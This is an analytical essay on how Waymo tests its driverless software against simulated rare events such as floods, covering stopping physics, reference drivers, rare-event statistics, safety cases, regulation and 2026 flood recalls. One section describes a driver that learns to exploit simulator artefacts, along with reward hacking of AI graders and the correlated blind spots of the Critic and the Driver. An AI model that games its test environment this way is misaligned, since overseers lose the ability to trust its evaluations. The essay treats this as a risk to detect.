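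Some combinations of speed and sight distance change what the test measures. To stop within distance d from speed v, a car has to decelerate at v² / (2d). If it first sees the water from 30 metres away, it has to brake at 2.1 m/s² from 25 mph and 6.7 m/s² from 45 mph, even if it reacts instantly. Braking at 2.1 m/s² is gentle, but 6.7 m/s² is close to an emergency stop on dry asphalt and may be impossible on a wet road. At 45 mph, the test therefore mainly measures whether the car slowed down before it could see the water.

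Water depth is hard to vary because the surface of muddy water looks the same at 8 centimetres as at 60. The car has to estimate depth from clues, such as how much of a parked car's wheels is under water, so the engineers need to make those clues match the depth they have chosen.

### What the simulator has to supply

The simulator has to return new sensor data at every step and calculate the water's effect on the car. It also has to record the water's true depth and everyone's position so that engineers can judge the result.

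The driving software's processing time also affects the result. Waymo's simulator doesn't run in real time, so without a correction the software could finish its calculations before the next sensor data arrived. Kusano and colleagues gave each part of the software a delay equal to the 95th percentile of its processing time on the road. At 45 mph, a car travels two metres further before braking if the software takes an extra tenth of a second.

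The people around the car also have to react, sometimes to moves they have rarely seen. If the Waymo Driver turns back from the water in a narrow street, oncoming drivers have to decide whether to wait, and logs probably contain few examples of that situation.

A driver who reacts realistically is different from one who tries to cause a crash. Zeng and colleagues show that when a program plans a dangerous cut-in against a car that is already responding, the other driver follows the tested car's evasive move, cuts in and brakes to a standstill. Their method avoids this by planning the cut-in first, against a car that hasn't reacted, and working out the response afterwards. The tested car also can't use information about the danger before it becomes observable.

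Even a good rollout needs repeating. When Kusano and colleagues ran the whole test set about ten times with the same software, the collision results usually changed by no more than 1.5%. That simulator relied heavily on recorded sensor data, so a generative one might vary more. Five rollouts without a failure cannot rule out a true failure rate of 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, since software with that failure rate would still pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

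### What counts as a pass

Waymo wrote in February that simulating rare events creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but a benchmark needs a rule for passing, and the announcement didn't give one. Counting collisions isn't enough in a flood test, because a car can drive into deep water and stall without hitting anything.

A better rule depends on the situation:

| Situation | Pass | Failure |
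|---|---|---|
| Clearly shallow water | Slow down and continue | Stop and block the street |
| Deep water, visible in time | Stop before it, then turn back or take another route | Enter it, or brake late and cause a crash behind |
| Deep water hidden by a bend | Approach slowly enough to stop | Arrive too fast to stop |
| Reliable flood warning before the trip | Take another route or refuse the trip | Set out and rely on the sensors |

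The shallow-water tests are necessary because a car that stopped for every puddle would otherwise get a perfect score. But if the car cannot determine that muddy water is shallow, stopping should count as a pass. The judgement has to take into account the information available to the car as well as the depth the engineers set.

A rollout that starts 100 metres before the water can't test whether the car should have set out at all. To test that, engineers have to give the routing software a flood warning and check what it does. This test needs no generated video and may prevent more trouble than the others.

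In its post on demonstrably safe AI, Waymo gives an example of the kind of judgement these cases need. A vehicle is burning ahead, but there is enough free space to drive past it. A model that reasons about the scene can still advise the Driver to turn around or take another route.

The scoring rules from Waymo's older programme would not count some flood failures. Its collision count excluded impacts only to the rear of the car and any collision while the car was stationary. This made sense when comparing how a car and a simulated human responded to the same emergency, but in a flood test it could omit a rear-end crash that the car provoked by braking late. A separate injury measure included rear impacts, but Kusano and colleagues excluded the risk of secondary crashes involving other road users, because predicting them would have required estimating how those people behave.

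They also describe a case where the collision count was misleading. A new software version braked earlier and harder for pedestrians instead of passing close to them. It had more simulated collisions than the old version in one group of scenarios, though it still met the standard for that group. The team considered its behaviour more cautious and left it unchanged.

### The Waymo Critic

Engineers can't watch every rollout, so Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to judge the driving. According to Waymo, it examines millions of road miles each week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles. It looks for unsafe or illegal driving and for smaller faults such as uncomfortable braking. Engineers can then focus on the most complex cases.

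The Critic also helps improve the Driver. When it flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates a better alternative and uses that as training data. Waymo then tests the change in the simulator, and the Critic checks whether it fixed the problem.

Waymo says that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate grader helps, but it can also be wrong, and Waymo doesn't appear to have published how often the Critic misses dangerous driving or flags safe driving. An outside reader would particularly want those figures for rare events, where the Critic may have as little experience as the Driver.

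### NIEON, a driver who always pays attention

To decide whether the Waymo Driver should have avoided a crash, Waymo compares it with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". NIEON represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, which no real person manages all the time.

NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear:

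response time = a + b × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event until the danger is fully apparent. Waymo fitted the line to real crashes and near misses. NIEON then brakes, or brakes and swerves left or right, and Waymo counts whichever option has the best outcome. This makes the standard stricter, because a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome. In its older programme, Waymo also set a faster response for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

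The Waymo Driver had to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and likely serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios. Kusano and colleagues report that it did but don't give the scores for each group.

In a smaller study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of driving in Chandler and put the Waymo Driver in the place of the person who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The Waymo Driver got into 16 conflicts that needed emergency action. It prevented 12 of the collisions, while NIEON prevented 10, made another five less severe and failed to improve one. The Waymo Driver removed 93% of the serious injury risk, compared with 84% for NIEON.

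These are good results for the Waymo Driver, but a difference of two crashes out of 16 could easily be due to chance. All four researchers worked at Waymo. An engineering society published the study in April 2026, but Waymo had released it in 2022, so it is weak evidence about the current software.

NIEON is also a poor benchmark for a flood test. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, NIEON starts the conflict with the Waymo Driver's speed and position. If the Waymo Driver came around a bend too fast to stop before the water, NIEON would start at the same speed and probably fail too, and the Waymo Driver would pass because a draw counts as a pass.

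### ReD, a driver who can anticipate

Waymo (2026) announced a more complete model, ReD (Reference Driver), in June. ReD can show how a careful driver notices a risk early and avoids a conflict. Waymo says it needs no hand-written rules or human labelling, so engineers could run it on thousands of scenarios.

Waymo developed the underlying model with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The simulated driver estimates how fast another vehicle is approaching from how quickly it grows in view. It predicts several things that vehicle might do, and at first assumes that people will follow the rules. When events don't match its predictions, evidence builds up that its current plan is unsuitable. Once the evidence reaches a threshold, it searches for a new plan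 that balances the need to avoid a crash against the drawbacks of braking hard or leaving its lane.

In one example, the car ahead starts braking. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 to decide on a new plan. Moving a foot to the brake pedal takes 0.2 more, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model to match human behaviour in two kinds of emergency, then tested it on a third without further adjustment. It closely matched the timing of people's reactions at an intersection where another driver failed to yield.

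The model also crashes where people do. In one scenario, an oncoming car drifts towards the driver, who can't tell whether it will turn back. Most human participants in a driving simulator collided with it, and the model collided in 82% of runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many plans, its collision rate fell to 52%.

This is a success for a model of human behaviour, but it complicates the model's use as a safety standard. If the reference driver usually crashes, the car can match it without doing well. Waymo calls ReD a "careful, competent" driver, but doesn't say in its announcement how it sets the model's planning ability for tests or how the Waymo Driver scores against it.

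The published tests also involve only one other vehicle, which doesn't react to the driver, and none involves water. ReD could in principle represent someone who turns back from a flood, but researchers would first need to add what careful people know about water and collect data on how they respond to it. The research code is available for non-commercial use, so outside researchers could start this work.

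### Training and testing in the same simulator

Waymo uses its simulator both to train the Driver and to test it, so a pass can be misleading. Suppose the simulator always gives flood water a faint ripple that real water lacks. During training, the Driver might learn to stop for the ripple. It would then pass every simulated flood test but drive into a real flood.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey of similar methods for robots, warns that software trained in a learned simulator may exploit the simulator's errors. Similarly, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an AI grader's accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't show how well it will judge a system trained against it.

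Robot experiments show one way this could happen. The world model in *WorldGym* (2025) overestimated the success of control software whose actions were unlike those in the model's training data, though it still ranked the versions correctly. In *GroundedDream* (2026), world models without an extra correction overestimated weaker software the most, which made the differences between versions look smaller. The Veo robot study, however, underestimated success. Engineers therefore can't apply one standard correction and have to measure the error for their own simulator, then again after training.

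Engineers can reasonably train a planner on generated scenes, just as pilots train in flight simulators. Zeng and colleagues used their scenes for both training and testing, and the training reduced a planner's failures in critical situations. But the size of the improvement depended on the length of the following gap required in the training examples, not on the generator. A planner can therefore improve on such tests partly by learning one simple habit, and engineers need to check whether that habit helps in other situations.

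Engineers usually guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. Holding back individual floods isn't enough if the Driver has trained on hundreds of others with the same ripple. A stronger test holds back every flood or uses a simulator built in a different way. If the Driver passed 98% of flood tests in the World Model but only 70% in a hand-built simulator, engineers would have a reason to investigate, although the hand-built simulator might be at fault.

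Better still, Waymo could fill a shallow basin on its test track with real water and see whether the car stops. Its older programme already relied mainly on sensor data recorded on a track, which don't contain a generative model's mistakes. Waymo hasn't said how it separates training scenes from test scenes in the World Model.

### When the Driver, Simulator and Critic share a model

The Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from one AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it into a large "teacher" for each job, then trains a smaller, faster "student" to imitate each teacher. Waymo describes this shared origin as a strength because improving the foundation model can help all three.

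A gap in the shared model could also affect all three. If the model has never learned that still, brown water can be deep, the Simulator might generate a flood that behaves like a wet road, the Driver might cross it, and the Critic might approve the drive as smooth and lawful.

Correlated errors can increase the share of scenes that both the Driver and the Critic misjudge. Suppose the Driver misjudges 5% of flood scenes and the Critic misjudges 4%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2% of scenes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, both are wrong in about 1.3%. If the Critic is wrong only in scenes where the Driver is also wrong, both are wrong in 4%, or 20 times as many as when the errors are independent.

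The last figure uses a correlation that *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports for language models judging the same claims. Using models from different families reduced the correlation but did not remove the shared blind spot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when models have the same developer or the same base architecture. Because both studies concern text, they make shared errors in Waymo's system plausible but do not show how common those errors are.

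This worry has good answers. In simulation, engineers know how deep the water is because they chose the depth, so a few lines of ordinary code can check whether the car entered it, independently of the Critic. The Critic can also use the whole rollout, including what happened after the Driver's decision, which makes the decision easier to evaluate. And the World Model builds on Genie 3, so some of its information about floods comes from outside Waymo's own model. It is unclear how much that helps, since part of the Driver was trained with Gemini, another Google model.

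Waymo's safeguards include a separate onboard validation layer, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said guardrails are needed because "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Axios pointed out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo. Thirumalai's argument is still reasonable, and it applies equally to the models that generate and judge the tests.

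The validation layer protects the car on the road, but it doesn't evaluate the simulator or the Critic. It may also depend on some of the same information as the Driver. Waymo says the part of its foundation model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating it. If those signals represent a flooded street as clear road, a check for collisions and traffic violations could approve a path into the water. Engineers can test for this by removing the flood from the Driver's representation of the scene and seeing whether the validation layer still stops the car.

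## What simulated rare events add to real and simulated miles

Even if the Waymo Driver passed every flood test in the World Model, Waymo would still have to weigh that result against its other evidence from hundreds of millions of real driverless miles and far more in simulation.

Real miles show how often things have gone wrong in the fleet's driving so far. Simulated miles are most useful for showing whether a new version of the software handles a chosen set of situations better than the old one. A generated rare event shows what the car might do in a situation it has hardly ever encountered, provided the simulation is accurate.

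### The crash record through June 2026

The nearly 200 million miles in Waymo's February announcement were "fully autonomous" miles. Waymo's crash statistics use a slightly different count, rider-only miles, which are miles without a human driver in the cities where it runs its ride service. The fleet had reached 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars. Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million through June 2026.

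The page compares the fleet's crash rate per million miles with the rate human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it has to file with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for any reported injury to allow for them. It doesn't correct the other two outcomes this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. It also weights the human rates toward the districts where its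 cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile.

Anyone can reproduce these results from the files Waymo publishes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found a smaller but still large difference over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06.

Waymo had three crashes involving serious injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its error bars, gives a 95% range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average behind a count of three, and even 8.8 would be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

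Empty cars are another possible explanation. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, and fewer people can be injured when a car that crashes is empty. This may improve the injury figures a little, but it can't explain the airbag figure, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

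So the record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they have been driving, but much weaker evidence about rare events. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and includes hardly any driving in snow. It also combines many versions of the software, most of which the company has since replaced. A car that drives into deep water and stalls would appear in the table only if someone was hurt or an airbag went off.

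### What it means never to have seen an event

Suppose the fleet has driven n miles without once encountering a certain event. If the event's exposure rate is r per mile, and encounters are independent of each other, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when

r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a fleet drives n miles without meeting an event, the upper bound on the event's rate is 3/n per mile at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. At any higher rate, the fleet would probably have met the event by now. For 200 million miles, the bound is one event per 67 million miles.

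A human driver would need many lifetimes to cover 67 million miles, but Waymo's fleet covers roughly 3.9 million a week. Its total grew from about 170 million to 270 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that rate, an event at the bound would happen to one of its cars about every 17 weeks, or about every 12 days with a fleet ten times the size. Waymo could therefore have driven 200 million miles without meeting an event and still need to prepare for it this year.

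More driving lowers the bound slowly. At 271 million miles, it is one per 90 million miles. To lower it to one per billion miles, the fleet would have to drive three billion miles without an encounter, which would take about 15 years at the pace of early 2026.

The rule also assumes that encounters are independent and that future driving will resemble past driving. Both assumptions often fail for rare events. Floods come in clusters, so the number of storms the fleet has driven through matters more than the number of miles. Miles driven in Phoenix and Los Angeles, however many, can't put a useful bound on how often a car will meet a snowplough in a colder city.

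### Why a simulated mile is not a sample of real driving

Waymo wrote in February of "billions of miles in virtual worlds" and in August of "tens of billions" of miles in simulation, though the August sentence could mean either a weekly figure or a total. Either way, the simulated miles greatly outnumber the real ones. If simulated miles could be treated as real ones in the rule of three, ten billion miles without a certain kind of crash would give an upper bound of one such crash per 3.3 billion miles.

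That calculation would be meaningless, because in a simulator an engineer decides how often a tornado appears, whether in every rollout or in none. The rule works for real miles because nobody decides what the car will meet. Its encounters depend on where riders go, the traffic and the weather, so they happen roughly as often as they do in that kind of driving.

Simulated miles also repeat each other. If each of Carcraft's 800 scenarios at one four-way stop covers a tenth of a mile and the engineers run them all on 50 versions of the software, the total is 4,000 miles, all at the same junction. These miles are useful for checking whether version 50 is better than version 49, but they include fewer unexpected situations than 4,000 miles of varied driving would.

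A simulator can produce something closer to a sample of real driving if its traffic imitates ordinary traffic, including how often people make mistakes. *TeraSim* (2025) used this approach to estimate a crash rate for Autoware, a free driving system. About 6,000 test runs gave one crash per 240 miles, around 2,000 times the human rate. But the researchers gave the software the true positions of everything around it, so the estimate covers only mistakes in planning. It also depends on the simulated drivers making mistakes as often as real ones do.

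Miles are an even less suitable measure for generated rare events. A rollout with a flooded street might cover a few hundred metres, and its value depends on what happens when the car reaches the water. It makes more sense to count rollouts and then estimate how often a real car would encounter that situation.

### Exposure multiplied by harm

The risk of driving a mile is the sum of the risks from everything that could happen in it:

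risk per mile = Σᵢ (exposure rate of event i) × (chance of harm if event i happens).

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a version of this formula that splits the second factor into the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences. The sum covers every situation within the car's operating limits, which are the roads, weather and other conditions in which it may drive without a human.

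Simulation can estimate only the second factor. A thousand simulated floods may show how often the car gets into trouble in a flood, but engineers need weather records, flood maps, police databases or the fleet's own logs to estimate how often it will encounter one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A certain event happens once every 10 million miles. Engineers run 1,000 rollouts of it, and two end in harm. The estimated risk is

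1/10,000,000 × 2/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile,

or 0.02 harms per 100 million miles. That would be negligible next to the human rate for serious-injury crashes, which is about 21 per 100 million miles.

Now suppose the simulator is wrong about something important, such as how flood water looks to the lidar, and the car would really fail 20% of the time. The risk is then 2 harms per 100 million miles, a hundred times the estimate. If each harm were a serious injury, this one event would cause more serious injuries per mile than the fleet has recorded from all causes. With two failures in 1,000 rollouts, the true failure rate in the simulator could be as high as about 0.7%. A million rollouts would narrow that range but wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all contain the same unrealistic water.

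Real driving could reveal a 20% failure rate in an event that occurs about once every 10 million miles. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles would have met the event about 27 times, and five or six of those encounters would have caused harm. The chance that none did would be about 0.4%. For events this common, a company with a large fleet can check the simulator's results against the fleet's driving record.

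It can't do so for an event that happens once every billion miles, because the fleet would have had only a 24% chance of encountering it. But at that rate, even a 20% chance of harm adds only 0.02 harms per 100 million miles, so it may seem odd to spend much effort on such an event.

Rare events matter because there may be many kinds of them. If a thousand different events each happened once every billion miles and caused harm 20% of the time, together they would add 20 harms per 100 million miles. That is close to human drivers' total rate of serious-injury crashes.

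Waymo's record is good evidence against a total that bad. If those thousand events were real and each harm were a serious injury, the fleet would have had about 54 serious-injury crashes by June 2026, but it had three from all causes. Real miles therefore put an upper limit on the total risk from rare events, including events nobody has thought of. Simulation can't do this, because the engineers' total includes only the events they listed.

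The real record can't show which rare events are dangerous, or how the total will change when the car's surroundings change. If Waymo starts driving in a city with heavy snow, its cars will meet dozens of events more often, and the old total will no longer apply. It also won't apply to a new version of the software, which may handle some event worse than the version that earned the good record. Generated rare events are most useful in these two cases, because they can give some warning before Waymo has real miles to study. They are less useful as proof that the current fleet is safe on its current streets, because the 271 million real miles are better evidence of that.

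### Counting unlikely crashes correctly

Simulated traffic that behaves normally almost never produces a crash, so engineers need many rollouts to estimate the rate of a rare one. To estimate a probability p to within a relative error ε, they need roughly 1/(pε²) rollouts. For a crash with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is 10 million rollouts.

Importance sampling reduces this number. The engineers make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator than it really is, then correct for the exaggeration when they count the crashes. Each crash receives a weight

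w = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability of that chain of events in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of rollouts.

Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in 1 of 1,000 real encounters, and the engineers make it do so in half of their rollouts. They then give each resulting crash a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 1,000 rollouts produce 50 such crashes, the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 crash in 10,000 encounters. At the real braking rate, 1,000 rollouts would produce an average of 0.1 crashes, so the engineers would probably see none.

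The method can save a lot of computing. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested driving software on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of freeway with five other vehicles. They ran a batch of simulations, picked out the most dangerous ones, made the next batch more like those, and repeated this many times. In the later batches, the other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For one of the rarest kinds, with 100,000 runs each, both methods estimated a rate of about 20 per million, with a standard error of 9 per million for this method and 14 per million for ordinary sampling.

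Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, reduced the number of simulated runs much further. In their simulator, the surrounding drivers behave normally nearly all the time, and a neural network decides when one of them should make a hostile move. They trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible, discarding more than 99% of the simulated driving. On a two-lane highway, the tested car then crashed in about 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with fewer than 2 in 10 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates matched. The new method needed an average of 91,000 runs to reach a set precision, while normal traffic needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many.

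Feng and colleagues also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. Reaching the same precision took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while testing in normal traffic would have taken more than 20 million runs. Overall, they report that their method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

Both teams could calculate the weights because they had recordings of ordinary traffic, which show how often drivers brake, change lanes or follow too closely. O'Kelly and colleagues say that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the underlying distribution of driving behavior can be estimated. Feng and colleagues covered only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road. They write that the method could extend to weather, but only with large-scale data from real driving.

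Those data don't exist for a tornado, which is why engineers would simulate one, so p(x) is unknown. When the scene is made from a typed prompt, q(x) is hard to calculate too, because nobody set the probability that the model would generate that particular funnel on that particular street. Without these two numbers, an engineer can't calculate the weight.

The missing weights affect even the second factor in the risk formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car fails in 1% of shallow floods and 30% of deep ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 15.5%, but if only one real flood in twenty is deep, the true rate is about 2.5%. The engineers could correct the estimate if a city's drainage records showed how deep its streets usually flood. They would find it much harder to learn how often elephants on roads stand still, walk away or charge.

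A search can find dangerous scenes even without good weights for how likely each scene is. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their method identifies dangerous situations efficiently even when the assumed distribution is wrong. Waymo can likewise use generated rare events to find and fix faults without claiming to know how often each fault would hurt someone.

### How Waymo decides to release new software

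To justify releasing a new version of its software, Waymo makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It doesn't rely on crash statistics alone because, according to Waymo, they show whether its cars have already reduced crashes, and the company has to argue that a new version is safe enough before releasing it.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo uses. It appeared nine months before Waymo announced the World Model, so it doesn't mention generated scenes of this kind, but Waymo could use them for several of the criteria.

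Simulated rare events fit most closely with Waymo's assessment of high-severity risks. Waymo keeps a list of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries, checks how well its tests cover them, and looks at how the car performs in each. It also tracks how often new kinds of situation turn up, which is a sensible way to deal with unknown events because a list that keeps growing is incomplete. A generated scene could fill a gap in the coverage when no log contains the situation.

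Collision avoidance testing, which uses NIEON as the benchmark, covers only emergencies that another road user starts, so it would cover a wrong-way driver but not a flood. A car stuck in water could count under a separate criterion for improper stops and "strandings", in which someone has to retrieve the car.

Another criterion compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles with a human benchmark. Waymo predicts the number from collisions and near misses in its testing and past service, including simulations of how those events might have ended. Because the calculation starts from events that happened, it is not obvious how it could include an invented one, such as an encounter with an elephant generated from a text prompt.

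Waymo has people weigh the twelve results instead of combining them into one number. Favarò and colleagues write that a "fully quantitative aggregate roll-up" of such different risks is "not currently achievable". Waymo therefore doesn't fill in the whole risk formula, and with so many exposure rates unknown, the result would be hard to believe if it did. The expert in charge of each method writes a report, a committee of senior managers drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has been enough to block a release.

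The Safety Board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude some conditions, such as denser fog, and introduce the new version gradually. It can also cap the fleet's total miles and divide them among cities. By the formula, a fleet limited to 4 million miles on a new version before the next review should meet an event that happens once every 10 million miles about 0.4 times. The cap limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do, though it doesn't make the car any better at handling the event.

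After the release, Waymo compares real crash data with its predictions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) presents this as confirmation that the predictions hold in real life. This is a strong check for common kinds of crash, because Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and a bad prediction soon becomes apparent. But a prediction about tornadoes could go unchecked for decades. Waymo therefore has the least real data for correcting its predictions about the events where it relies most on simulation.

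Waymo has not published how much weight it gives generated scenes in this process. Favarò and colleagues write that a new method usually enters the process "on an informative basis" and may later become part of the formal review. Generated rare events could be at either stage. They also don't give the targets for each criterion, so an outsider can't tell how badly the car would have to do in a simulated flood before Waymo delayed a release.

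One group at Waymo runs the tests, another writes the safety case, and a further reviewer, also at Waymo, checks for bias.

### What the rules required in 2026

Waymo's statistics draw on crash reports that the federal government requires. According to Waymo, companies must report even crashes with minor damage, and NHTSA can investigate if it thinks the reports are inconsistent. This gives the public better data on robotaxi crashes than on human drivers' crashes, but the data cover only crashes that have already happened on real roads and don't show whether the company had tested the situation beforehand.

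The UN's new rules, which its forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026, go further (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and, as UN News (2026) reports, run an audited safety management system. Their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, much like those in the EU's 2022 regulation. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, the draft set no single performance figure that every vehicle had to reach. That seems reasonable, given how little anyone knows about how often vehicles encounter rare events, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. The UN's adoption doesn't by itself change what Waymo has to do in American cities.

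California approved new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 test miles for cars, according to Automotive Fleet, and the company must also prepare a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

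The two phases total 100,000 miles. By the rule of three, a company that completed them without encountering a given type of event could conclude only that it happens less than about once every 33,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about an hour and a half. The mileage requirement can reveal that a car drives badly in ordinary traffic, but any evidence about floods or wrong-way trucks has to come from the safety case.

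According to another law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company that later makes any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, needs a modified permit and must meet further mileage and safety-case requirements.

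## Floods and closed freeway lanes in 2026 as a check on the method

In February 2026, Waymo published its video of a simulated flooded cul-de-sac. On 20 April, an empty Waymo slowed down at a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, then drove in. The water carried it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). By the end of November, Waymo had recalled its driverless cars once because of that flood and twice because cars had driven into closed freeway lanes.

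The recall reports allow a rough comparison between these failures and what a simulator could have revealed beforehand. Manufacturers write these reports themselves and file them with NHTSA, so the explanations are Waymo's own. The recalls don't require taking cars to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and can update their software or change where and when they drive.

### The car that slowed but did not stop

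NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. Waymo describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when it detects a flooded lane it might not be able to cross. In San Antonio, the car detected potentially too deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed.

By this account, the software recognised the hazard and then made the wrong decision. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank and did not give the distance at which the car detected the water. A car braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² from 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop, so if the software recognised the flood from much closer than that, late detection was also part of the problem.

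A car that can't tell how deep the water is has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the water is too deep, D the harm of driving into deep water, and S the harm of stopping for shallow water. Stopping is the better choice when pD is greater than (1 − p)S, which means when

p > S / (S + D).

Suppose engineers judge that driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then stop if there is more than about a 2% chance that the water is too deep. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because someone may hit the car from behind. If a needless stop there is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 17%. A trade-off like this might explain why the defect appeared only on higher-speed roads, but that is a guess.

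The car detected the flood from its real sensor data, so the fault was in what the software did next. More realistic simulated water would probably not have exposed this fault. Even a simulator like Carcraft, which gave the software the positions of objects directly, might have exposed it. An engineer could have marked a lane as flooded, set the speed limit to 40 mph, and checked whether the car stopped.

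Tests using Waymo's February scene could easily have missed the defect, because the scene shows a cul-de-sac, where cars drive slowly, and finding the defect required simulating a flood on a faster road. The Waymo Driver might have passed every test on that street and still driven into the flood in San Antonio.

The simulator also had to show what happens after a bad decision. Without a buoyancy calculation, a simulated car would drive through a flood and out the other side. A real car starts to float when it displaces its own weight of water. If it weighs 2.2 tonnes and its body covers 8.5 square metres, it floats when the water is about 26 centimetres above its floor (2.2 / 8.5), assuming the body keeps the water out at first. If the floor is 17 centimetres above the road, the flood is then 43 centimetres deep. The tyres lose their grip, and a current can carry the car away. An engineer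 can add this calculation to a simulator without any video model.

### Keeping the cars away from the water

Waymo changed its operating limits on the day of the flood, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. The restriction reduces the number of floods the cars encounter but doesn't improve how they respond to them.

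When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. In a letter dated 11 May, NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. In November, Waymo was still suspending service when streets flooded, which would be sensible even if it had finished the new software by then.

Navarro and Clayton report that floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in San Antonio earlier in April. Waymo had begun operating in the city only in February. The recall report's chronology starts with the flood of 20 April.

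After the earlier incident, Waymo probably had a log of one of its cars in a real flood. Engineers could have used the World Model to generate the same water on faster roads from that log. Waymo hasn't said whether they did, and they had at most about three weeks to find and fix the fault. Tightening the cars' operating limits after the first incident would have been quicker.

### San Francisco in November

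Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manholes and covering two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes still usable, and made the traffic jam worse.

Stopping was the right choice if the car couldn't tell how deep the water was. It then failed to find a way out, which was much less dangerous than the failure in San Antonio. A flood test that ends as soon as the car stops would count this as a pass. Engineers would discover that the car blocks the street only if they let the rollout continue.

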